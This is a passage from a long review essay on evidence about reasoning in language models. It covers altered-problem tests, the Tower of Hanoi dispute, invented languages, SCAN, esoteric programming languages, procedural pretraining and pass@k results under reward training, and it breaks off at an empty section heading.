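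Tenenbaum's examples of uneven performance are more direct evidence about the models. OpenAI's o1 scored as well as the top 0.1% of American high school students on a hard mathematics contest, but couldn't play tic-tac-toe successfully. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the same contest and under 75% on one for third and fourth graders. A person with those scores would be very strange. However, the unevenness may come from what developers chose to train the models on, rather than from a limit on what models can learn from text.

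Tenenbaum would rather use language models as translators. In one experiment, people read descriptions of red and yellow blocks stacked on a table and judged whether more red or yellow ones would fall off if someone bumped the table. A language model turned each description into a program, and a physics simulation ran it. The results matched people's judgments almost as well as an earlier simulation based on pictures did.

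A newer prototype that reasons about sports matches relies more on the language model. When a new fact comes up, such as a player having a stomach virus, the model proposes how it would affect the result, and a program then calculates the probabilities. Deciding which causes matter is a large part of reasoning, so the prototype's success suggests that language models have learned more than grammar.

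### How much experience people need

Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a person learns language from 10 to 100 million words. By that estimate, a model trained on one trillion words has had 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as a person, and a model trained on ten trillion has had 100,000 to 1 million times as much. Someone who listened to 150 words a minute for 12 hours a day would need about 25,000 years to hear a trillion words.

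Griffiths and colleagues attribute the difference to inductive biases, which are the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some explanations over others. Suppose two learners are told that "1, 2 → 3" is correct. One might guess that "3, 4 → 5" is also correct, because the numbers continue in order. The other might guess "3, 4 → 3", because the first example also ended in 3. Both guesses fit the example. A learner whose biases suit the world needs fewer examples, and babies seem to be born with some useful biases, such as a tendency to track objects and look for causes.

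Some people reply that evolution did the human equivalent of pretraining. This is partly right. Evolution could have passed on a good way of learning, but not anything like the contents of a training set. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which at 2 bits each is at most 750 megabytes. A trillion words of text take up over 5 terabytes, about 7,000 times as much. An inherited way of learning would explain why children learn quickly, but it would also mean that a learning method small enough to fit in a genome needs far less text than present methods do.

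It may be fairer to compare an adult with a pretrained model, which can learn some new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Griffiths and colleagues point out that pretraining gives a network very different biases from those it started with, especially if the training includes practice at learning new tasks.

Children also see and act. By Rothschild's figure of 2.5 megabytes for 30 seconds of poor-quality video, a child awake for 12 hours a day takes in about 5 terabytes by the age of four, which is close to the size of a trillion words. Measured in bytes, the gap between children and models almost disappears. But most of what a child sees is repetitive, and children born blind also learn to talk. Acting may matter more, because children can ask a question or try something and see what happens, while a model in pretraining can't choose its next example. Some newer tests measure how efficiently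 a player learns by acting, counting the moves needed to work out an unfamiliar game.

Another approach is to train a network on only as many words as a child hears. Teams in the BabyLM Challenge compete to train the best model under such a limit, and Tenenbaum cites its 2023 findings to support his view that language models capture language better than thought. Models trained on this little text write much worse than large ones, so children evidently learn more from the same number of words. But this comparison can't separate the effect of children's inborn biases from that of everything else they experience.

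A model that needs trillions of words of training text can still do well on any subject that people have written about at length. Its inefficiency matters most where there is little to learn from, as in a new branch of science or the unwritten habits of a workplace. Success in such cases depends on how quickly the trained model learns, and the amount of text used to train it is only a rough guide to that.

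## Tests with altered and invented problems

A model that has read trillions of words may answer a well-known problem by remembering it, or one much like it. To test for this, researchers change the problem so that memory no longer helps but the logic stays the same, and see whether the score falls. For example, they might ask for the third day of a week that starts on Thursday. The correct answer is Saturday, but a model that has only memorized that weeks start on Monday may answer Wednesday.

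Altering a problem can also make it harder for reasons unrelated to memory, so the best of these studies test people on both versions too. Developers have since replaced the models tested before 2025, but the same arguments about what the results mean recur with each new test.

### Scrambled alphabets

A letter-string puzzle might ask what i j k l becomes if a b c d becomes a b c e. Most people say i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, did better than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of these puzzles. It also matched or beat people on several other kinds of analogy, without any training on the tasks. They concluded that GPT-3 had developed an ability to reason by analogy.

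Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this ability with unfamiliar alphabets. They moved between 2 and 20 letters to new positions, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed the new order with each puzzle. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets and did about as well on the altered ones as on the normal one. GPT-3 averaged 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%, and all three did much worse when the alphabet changed, especially when it was made of symbols.

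The models had a similar weakness with grids of digits, in which the solver must find the pattern and fill in a blank, normally in the bottom right corner. When Lewis and Mitchell put the blank in a random place instead, people's scores rose from 72% to 77%, but GPT-4's fell from 81% to 48%. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly changed either score. When the blank comes last, a model can answer just by continuing the text, which may be why moving it lowered GPT-4's score so much.

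Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, proposed a different explanation for the letter-string results. Using a scrambled alphabet requires working out each letter's position, and language models were bad at counting. They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. In their alphabet, q a h v g m and k w b f z t are both runs of neighbouring letters. Told that q a h v becomes q a h m, GPT-4 used code to look up the letters' positions, found that the last letter had moved two places, and correctly turned k w b f into k w b t.

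When it could use code, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 puzzles with steps of one place and 30 of 60 with steps of two, about as well as people did. It did significantly worse without code. Results were nearly the same with a new alphabet, so GPT-4 hadn't simply memorized the published puzzles.

Counting is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Without code, GPT-4 had to give only its answer, while with code it could write out its reasoning first. Writing out the reasoning may account for some of the improvement, because a model can compute so little in one pass. Lewis and Mitchell had also checked that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets, and the simplest puzzles need little more counting than that. Counting also doesn't explain the trouble with the grids, since GPT-4 could locate the blank in all nine positions.

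Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave the scrambled-alphabet puzzles to five newer models:

| Model | Steps of one place | Steps of two places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

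People had scored 51.5% on the puzzles with steps of two, so four of the five models now do better than people and one does much worse. The models don't seem to have had a code tool, which suggests that the best ones can do the counting in their own written steps. Long and colleagues tested only letter strings, so their results don't show whether a misplaced blank would still cause errors.

Some of the low scores may not be failures of reasoning. Suppose x k l y w becomes x y l k w, and the task is to change h r q a j in the same way. The intended rule is to put the letters in the order of the scrambled alphabet, which gives j r q a h. But swapping the second and fourth letters also fits the example, and gives h a q r j. Webb and colleagues found that 46% of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. When the task was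 to repair a sequence with steps of two, GPT-4 got all ten puzzles wrong, but each answer followed a valid alternative rule. Qwen3.8-27B got 3% on that task and GLM-5.3 got 7%, but the scoring accepted only the intended answer.

### Changed names and numbers

GSM8K is a widely used set of multi-step mathematics word problems. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* that GPT-4 scored 92% on it. They doubt that such scores always measure what they seem to, and cite GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test in which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed the names and numbers in problems of this kind. Models that had done well on the originals could do worse on the new versions.

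Even one problem has too many versions to memorize. If it contains three numbers, each from 2 to 50, there are 49 × 49 × 49 = 117,649 versions. The tests also included clauses that don't affect the answer. Suppose Mia picks 12 apples on Monday and 9 on Tuesday, and 3 of Tuesday's apples are small. She has 21 apples, but a model that tries to use every number may subtract the 3 and answer 18.

These changes test different things. A new name should make no difference to anyone who is reasoning, so a drop in accuracy after that change is hard to excuse. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, as when 6 × 7 becomes 38 × 47, and a model may make a mistake even though it understands the problem. An irrelevant clause tests whether the solver understands the question. Schoolbook problems rarely contain unnecessary numbers, so some people would probably subtract the small apples too, and researchers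 need to know how many would do so to interpret a model's drop in accuracy.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' results on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest with new problems each year. People did better on the 2025 exam, so it was probably no harder, but the models did worse. This suggests that the models had seen some of the 2024 problems in training.

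Models have since become far better at mathematics. A system that can prove previously unproved theorems is unlikely to fail a school problem just because the numbers have changed. Irrelevant details might still mislead it, because skill at hard problems doesn't guarantee skill at easy ones, as GPT-5.2's uneven contest scores showed.

### The Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking* made puzzles longer instead of disguising them. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The method is the same for any number of discs, so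 a solver who understands it shouldn't need a new idea for a taller stack.

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On small puzzles the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and on large ones both kinds scored close to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs, and giving them the method didn't help. As puzzles approached the size the reasoning models could no longer solve, the models also started to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

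Critics of language models took this as proof that the models can't really reason. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, blamed the test instead. One objection was that the models didn't have room for the answers. By Lawsen's estimate each move takes about 10 tokens:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed for the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
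| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A model limited to 64,000 tokens can't list the moves for 13 or more discs, however well it reasons, and Apple's team later dropped puzzles with more than 12 discs from the study. But the limit doesn't explain the failures at eight discs, where the list takes only 4% of it. Lawsen accepts this in a revised version, and argues that the models were cutting their answers short. One model's output said it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

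The errors don't fit well with the idea that the models were shortening their answers to save space. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move usually came about 40 moves into the 255 needed for eight discs, and within the first 100 or so of the 1,023 needed for ten. Saving space would explain missing moves, but not illegal ones.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs. In a small number of trials, nearly all the programs were correct, and they took fewer than 5,000 tokens. The models could evidently supply a method that produces all 32,767 moves. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the program is a standard exercise and was probably in the training data, so writing it shows little about reasoning. That is fair, but it also means the Tower of Hanoi tests whether a model can carry out a known method for hundreds of steps without a mistake,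 and is a poor test of whether it can find one.

### River crossings and reruns

Another of Apple's puzzles had a more basic flaw, because some cases were impossible to solve and the study counted them as failures. In this puzzle, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Six or more pairs can never get across in a boat with three seats. Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible cases from the revised version, but pointed out that the models mostly failed with three or more pairs, and that three pairs need only 11 crossings.

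Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but limited the river crossings to ones that have a solution. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat with four seats. This is easier than it sounds, because one pair can ferry all the others over, one pair at a time, in 99 trips out and 98 back. The hardest cases had four or five pairs and a boat with three seats, a setup with few solutions. The number of pairs is therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning a crossing needs.

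Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked a model for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, each time telling it where the discs were, and it still struggled at around eight discs. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved discs back and forth without making progress. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models had 30,000 tokens for stacks of up to eight discs and never ran out, so a lack of tokens was not the main problem there either.

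Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that nothing collapses. In their account, a model's attention to earlier tokens is always slightly off. The small errors add up over a long task, and when the total passes a threshold the model writes a wrong token. They derive a formula for accuracy that depends on the task's length c and on two numbers fitted to each model and prompt. These are an error rate r, and roughly the number of directions in which the model can go wrong, q. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to

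accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% for a solution of length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. Each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the solution, so adding three discs could cut a model's accuracy from about 98% to about 6%, even if it used the same method throughout.

Raju and Netrapalli's formula fitted well in most of their tests, which covered eight tasks, three models and about 200,000 prompts, though it failed completely in one case. If they are right, telling a model the method doesn't help because the model already knows it and makes slips in carrying it out. Their theory is also consistent with one of Apple's checks, in which DeepSeek-R1 still failed at eight discs after the researchers removed the random element from its choice of tokens. The errors that Raju and Netrapalli describe arise inside the network, before that choice. Their theory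 is less useful for explaining failures on the small river crossings, where models went wrong after about four moves and probably had trouble finding a solution at all. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples in training.

Models working without tools still struggle with long, exact procedures. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) again found that performance dropped sharply once problems passed a certain size, and that models sometimes stated a rule correctly and then broke it. It warns against concluding that the models stop reasoning. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found that two leading models still failed on problems with many dependent steps, but did far better when they could run code.

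*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a remedy other than code. Its system of language models solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes over a million steps, without a mistake. If each step had even a 0.01% chance of an uncorrected error, a perfect run would be practically impossible, so such a system needs a very reliable way to avoid or catch errors.

A model's failure to list 255 moves correctly is also a poor predictor of whether it can find a proof. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) points out that reasoning models went on to win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in a single attempt.

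### Languages that nobody speaks

Critics often call language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. The strong version of this criticism is that models only reproduce superficial patterns, such as which words tend to appear together. Zimmerman and colleagues tested this claim by describing invented languages to models in plain English and asking them to write in those languages, without any examples of correct output. A test of Veres's argument about new Python syntax would be similar, because a model would have to apply a rule directly from its definition.

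The study tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama base model and a Qwen model with and without a chain of thought. Each model generated 50 responses per language.

One experiment gave models a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. One prompt asked for an ordinary English story, while the other said that the pairs were the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. A model that only echoed its prompt would use the pairs about equally often in both stories. In GPT-4o's typical new-language story, the listed pairs made up 57% of all letter pairs, compared with 0.2% in its typical English story. OLMo and Qwen also showed large differences, but Llama's use of the pairs didn't reliably differ between the two prompts.

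In another experiment, the models had to add an irrelevant verb ending in "-qw" after every verb. When the prompt stressed that the added verb should have nothing to do with the first, all the models chose verbs less similar in meaning to the first. They responded to an instruction about meaning even though related words usually appear together in English.

Translation between two invented systems was harder. In one, "-qw" marks the past, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future, while in the other, "-jx" marks the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future. Copying an ending therefore changes the tense. The task combined about 15 such rules, and every model got closer to the right answer than random strings did. A more difficult version used only numbers and punctuation, so that the answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical similarity to the correct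 answer was 0.65 for Qwen with a chain of thought, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen occasionally got a translation exactly right.

Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that a model can learn an abstraction, such as tense, but struggle to use it with unfamiliar words. As evidence, they note that most models did worse at writing stories in rare letter pairs than at adding irrelevant verbs. The letter-pair task involves one main rule and the verb task two or three, but the verb task keeps the English vocabulary. They call this explanation speculation, and the evidence for it is thin. The tasks were scored differently, so their scores aren't really comparable. Strange strings also split into more tokens than English words do, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake. And when a model fails, the experiment can't show whether it didn't grasp the rule or grasped it but couldn't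 produce the output.

The successes are more informative than the failures because word patterns alone can't easily explain them. Searches of eight large training collections found almost no trace of the test material. But a skeptic about scaling doesn't have to hold the strong parrot view; Ruthenis, for example, accepts that models learn broad, reusable modules but denies that they can make new ones. The failures provide little evidence about current limits, since none of the models was among the best of 2026. No people took the test either, and many would find a language made of punctuation very hard. Other researchers have applied the same idea to code, using obscure programming languages.

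### What a drop or a recovery proves

When people also do worse on an altered problem, the change has probably made it harder, so the model's drop should be compared with theirs. In Lewis and Mitchell's grids, people gained about 6 points when the blank moved and GPT-4 lost 33, a gap of 39 points that added difficulty can't explain. Their hardest letter puzzles are much less useful for this comparison because people and GPT-4 failed most of them even with the normal alphabet. These puzzles combined three complications, such as doubled letters or a reversed order, and people solved only 26% of them, against 20% for GPT-4. Neither did much worse when the alphabet changed.

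Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested GPT-3 on a scrambled alphabet before Lewis and Mitchell did. They used human scores only to check that their puzzles made sense. On this approach, a model doesn't have to match people, but if it fails a puzzle that people can solve, the failure can fairly be counted against it.

A much larger drop in a model's score than in people's doesn't show that the model was only remembering. GPT-4 still solved 48% of the grids with a misplaced blank, and memory probably doesn't explain all of those. People have a milder version of the same problem. They do much better at the four-card puzzle when it is about drinking ages than when it is about letters and numbers, but few would conclude from this that people can't reason.

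In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell argues that researchers lack good ways to measure machine cognition and should adapt methods that psychologists use with babies and animals. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. Hans was reacting to tiny movements that his questioners made when he reached the right number, and he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

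Mitchell advises looking for cues like these before crediting a machine with reasoning, and her study with Lewis gives an example. Webb, Holyoak and Lu had asked GPT-4 which of two stories had the same pattern of causes as a third. GPT-4 was right on 16 of 18 problems when the correct story came first, but on only 11 when it came second. Lewis and Mitchell found that the order of the answers didn't affect people. Another cue was that the correct story tended to match the original sentence by sentence, so a solver could often find it without thinking about causes.

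A recovery can overstate a model's reasoning ability, because a published test can become training data. Hodel and West's scrambled alphabet has been public since 2023, and Long and colleagues used the same puzzles in 2026, so GPT-5.4 may have been trained on them. Memorized answers probably don't fully explain its results, though. Its accuracy on puzzles with steps of one place rose from 89% to 99% with more reasoning effort, and recalling an answer shouldn't take much effort.

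Researchers could rule out memorized answers by using a newly scrambled alphabet for each puzzle, since there are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible orders. But developers can train a model on millions of scrambled alphabets, and it might then handle any alphabet but still fail when someone changes a puzzle in a different way. Ruthenis would say that the model had gained one more module. To test for broader ability, researchers would have to invent a kind of change that no developer has trained on, and try it on models before publishing it.

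## What pretraining gives and what later training adds

Tests of finished models rarely show where an ability came from, because developers seldom publish their training data. Some researchers therefore train models themselves, changing one thing at a time. They mostly use small models, which are cheap enough to train many times, so it is often unclear whether the results hold for the largest models.

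### "Jump" and "jump twice"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about systematic thought into an experiment. They created SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. A network reads a command and outputs the actions it calls for, so "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. Lake and Baroni trained small recurrent networks, an older type that reads one word at a time, on some of the commands and tested them on others.

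In the test that gave SCAN its reputation, a network saw "jump" only on its own, but saw "walk", "run" and "look" in every possible combination. It then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice". Other versions held back different commands:

| What was new in the test | Best network's accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| "Turn left" in combinations | 90.3% |
| Longer action sequences than in training | 20.8% |
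| "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% |

The contrast between "turn left" and "jump" suggests that the networks hadn't learned rules such as "x twice means do x, then do x again". A learner that had grasped this rule wouldn't need to see x used elsewhere. The networks had seen left turns in many settings, because turning left is also part of commands like "walk left", but the JUMP action appeared only with the bare command "jump". Adding eight combined "jump" commands to the training data raised accuracy on the remaining ones to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%, so the networks could generalize, but they needed far more examples than a learner that knew the rule would need.

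Even their successes were odd. One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but got "jump right and turn left" wrong.

Lake and Baroni concede that the "jump" test may be unfair, since a network can't learn from the data that jumping is the same kind of thing as walking. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) found that SCAN doesn't always test the kind of generalization it was designed for. When they reversed the task, so that a network had to work out the command from the actions, models that did well on SCAN didn't necessarily do well. A high score on SCAN is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the rules.

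### Practice at generalizing

Six years later, the same two researchers got a network to pass by changing what it was trained on. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) used meta-learning, which means training a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning. They created 100,000 problems, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In each problem, the network received up to 14 instructions with their answers, then had to carry out new instructions in the same grammar. Because word meanings changed from one problem to the next, the network couldn't rely on memorizing them and had to work them out from the examples each time.

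After training the network, Lake and Baroni froze its parameters and tested it and 25 people on a new grammar. In this grammar "dax" means a red circle and "lug" a blue one. "Dax fep" means three red circles, and "dax kiki lug" means a blue circle followed by a red one, because "kiki" reverses the order of what's on either side. The people's answers followed the grammar exactly 80.7% of the time. In its most systematic training run, the network's answers did so 82.4% of the time, or 100% when it always gave its most likely answer. It also did about as well as people when the answer was longer than any in the examples. The network was a standard transformer with only 1.4 million parameters and no built-in rules.

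The network made some of the same mistakes as people, such as treating every word as the name of a colour. But Lake and Baroni had included such mistakes in its training at roughly the rate people made them, so the resemblance doesn't show that the network developed them on its own.

The method also solved the "jump" test, where the same kind of transformer got 99.27% of the commands wrong after ordinary training and only 0.22% wrong after meta-learning. This is strong evidence against the view that networks can't be systematic without built-in symbols, and it supports Browning and LeCun's view that networks can learn to follow rules.

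However, the network failed every one of SCAN's longer sequences. Lake and Baroni conclude that it can handle new grammars that resemble those it practised on, but not a kind of generalization it never practised. They add that no child learns by working through thousands of invented grammars. Ordinary text may contain some practice of this sort, since documents often introduce new names and terms and then use them in new sentences. If so, pretraining on enough varied text might produce some of the same ability without anyone planning it.

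### Easy problems in obscure languages

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, tested how far pretraining had got by asking six models to write very simple programs in two esoteric programming languages, which are designed as curiosities rather than for practical work. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. In Befunge, the instructions sit on a grid that the program can travel across in any direction. Both can express any algorithm that Python can. The prompts contained each language's full rules and some explained examples.

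| Task | GPT-4o | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brainfuck: print a two-letter word | 13% | 65% |
| Brainfuck: copy five characters | 0% | 95% |
| Brainfuck: sort five items | 0% | 1% |
| Befunge: print a two-letter word | 100% | 93% |
| Befunge: list Fibonacci numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge: calculate a factorial | 0% | 0% |

The printing scores are for prompts with ten examples. GPT-4o was an ordinary model and o1 was a reasoning model, so o1's lead in Brainfuck suggests that reward training can help with unfamiliar material. But this training didn't help with the Befunge tasks that required a real algorithm.

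Newer models still program far worse in esoteric languages than in common ones. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five newer models 80 problems to solve in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript, but the highest score in any esoteric language was 11.2%, or nine problems. GPT-5.4 reached that score in Befunge, after seeing the results of its failed programs and correcting them up to five times. All nine problems were from the easiest quarter, and no model solved a harder one in any esoteric language. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

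The errors varied with how rare the language was. In Brainfuck and Befunge, the programs often ran but did the wrong thing, because GPT-5.4 chose a sensible algorithm but made mistakes translating it. In the three rarer languages, 70–100% of its programs broke the language's rules and wouldn't run, even though the prompt included those rules.

These results are evidence against the idea that the models just reason from whatever rules they receive. But no people took either test, and the languages' inventors deliberately made them hard to use, so the gap between 100% and 11% reflects both the languages' unfamiliarity and their difficulty. A fairer test would use a new language about as convenient as Python and compare the models with programmers who were also new to it.

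### Should reasoning come first?

Han and colleagues blame pretraining for these failures. A model predicting text like "5 + 3 = 8; 2 + 1 = 3" can lower its loss by learning that an equals sign comes after the second number, without learning to add. Most text also gives results without the steps that produced them. A model can memorize "3 × 4 = 12", whereas "3 × 4 = 4 + 4 + 4 = 12" shows a method that also works for other numbers. They argue that the resulting reasoning is entangled with particular facts and wordings, and that later reward training can't fully undo this.

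Han and colleagues draw their main analogy from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo first imitated human games and then improved through reward training. Its successor AlphaZero started from random play, learned only from winning and losing, and became stronger. Han and colleagues repeated the comparison on a small 9 × 9 board, where a program trained only by reward always beat one that had imitated top players. They also tested an imitator that got reward training, with a penalty for straying from its earlier play. The reward-only program won 66% of games against it when the penalty was mild and 92% when it was strict.

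So the penalty caused much of the gap between the two programs. Han and colleagues accept that both could end up playing equally well without the penalty and with unlimited training. But they argue that developers of language models can't just remove it, because the models may start producing gibberish that happens to earn rewards.

They also ran an experiment in which a language model with 1.5 billion parameters had to choose the vector at right angles to a given one. The pretrained model was right on 89% of test questions, and reward training raised this to 93%. When the researchers trained it on correct answers without working before the reward training, it scored 100% on the training questions but only 80% on the test questions. It had learned to answer immediately and no longer wrote out steps for the reward to improve. This suggests that training on bare answers can do harm, but both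 versions started from the same pretrained model, so the experiment doesn't show that pretraining itself does.

Reward training can't start from scratch on ordinary language. With 40,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶ different ten-token strings, and almost none would earn a reward. Han and colleagues therefore propose first rewarding success at artificial tasks with far fewer possible tokens, then moving on to language. They would also keep knowledge in a separate memory and give the reasoning network access to only a little of it at a time, so that the network has fewer misleading patterns to pick up.

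They recognize that knowledge and reasoning may not be so easy to separate. Someone who pours very hot coffee into a porcelain cup instead of a metal one may be reasoning about heat or just remembering what people usually do.

Ordinary pretraining also appears to teach methods as well as facts. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates which pretraining documents most affected a model's answers. For factual questions, the influential documents often contained the answer and differed from one question to the next. For simple mathematics problems, the same documents tended to influence answers to many problems of the same type, and they usually contained a method, such as a formula or a piece of code, rather than the answer. The models were evidently not just looking up results. But the problems were simple, and people had written down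 methods for solving them many times, so the study doesn't show what a model does when no document contains a suitable method.

### Starting with abstract data

Other researchers have tried a milder version of Han and colleagues' proposal. They keep ordinary pretraining but first briefly train the model to predict meaningless sequences generated by a simple program. For example, the model may have to sort a list of random symbols or remove the duplicates.

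Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, found that adding just 0.1–0.3% of this kind of data made models of up to 1.3 billion parameters better at predicting text, code and mathematics. The models could also reach the usual loss with 55% of the normal amount of text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics. In a separate experiment, training a tiny network on balanced brackets, like "( [ ] )", raised its accuracy at finding one item in a list of 30 from 10% to 98%. Shuffling the abstract sequences removed the benefits on such simple tasks, so the networks were learning something from the order of the symbols.

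Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, first trained models on data from grids of cells that change according to rules. Starting with 164 million tokens of this data helped later language learning more than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of good-quality text.

How long the benefit lasts depends on when the model sees the data. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep track of a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first one removed. If a program adds A, adds B, removes an item and adds C, the stack contains A and C. Models that began with this task later scored up to 3.9 points higher, out of 100, on questions in which each step depends on the one before. They did no better on questions that only compare separate facts. A very similar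 task, in which the program removes the oldest item instead of the newest, didn't help.

The advantage remained after 2.7 billion tokens of ordinary text, all that the smaller model received. It was smaller when the stack task came partway through pretraining, and it disappeared when the task came afterwards. Training on the stack task early therefore seems to change how the model learns from everything that follows.

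Shinnick and colleagues also found that the models with better reasoning had about the same loss as the others, or slightly higher. Scaling laws predict loss, so they could fail to predict such a difference at all.

All this work used small models, with at most 3 billion parameters. A large model that reads trillions of tokens might learn the same habits from code and mathematics anyway, so the early stage would save time without making the finished model any better. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports the longest test so far, with experiments of up to 100 billion tokens. It found that models that started with formal logic reached 80% accuracy on language tests with 36 billion fewer tokens than usual, but this large advantage could shrink with further training.

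These experiments support the idea that learning abstract rules first makes later learning easier. They don't test the more radical part of Han and colleagues' proposal, because the models learned from the abstract data through prediction rather than reward.

### One attempt or many

Reasoning models do much better than the base models they come from, but Patel's skeptic would say that reward training only brings out abilities the base models already had. Researchers check this by letting both models try each problem many times and measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

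If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that has an 8% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 98% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts, because the chance of failing all 50 is 0.92⁵⁰, or about 2%.

A base model can therefore do worse than its reward-trained version when each gets one attempt at a problem, but better when each gets many. Suppose a base model has an 8% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. After reward training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate on one attempt rises from 8% to 45%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 50 attempts falls from 98% to 50%.

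Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. They trained one model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 competition-style mathematics problems and tested it on others of the same kind:

| Steps of reward training | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
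| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reward training nearly tripled the score on a single attempt, while the number of problems the model could solve at all slowly fell. In another comparison, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination at least once. The reward-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

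Some of these correct answers could be lucky guesses. Every answer in that contest is a whole number from 0 to 999, and the models had 1,024 attempts at each problem. That many random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working for the problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had at least one valid solution to five of the six of these contest problems they could judge, and to 24 of 25 from a set of easier word problems. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

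Their explanation is that a model writes what pretraining has made likely, and anything very different is usually nonsense, so the reward mostly strengthens methods the model already sometimes used. Training a small model on a stronger model's written solutions did expand the range of problems it could solve, because those solutions contained methods it wouldn't have found on its own.

### Whether reward training creates anything new

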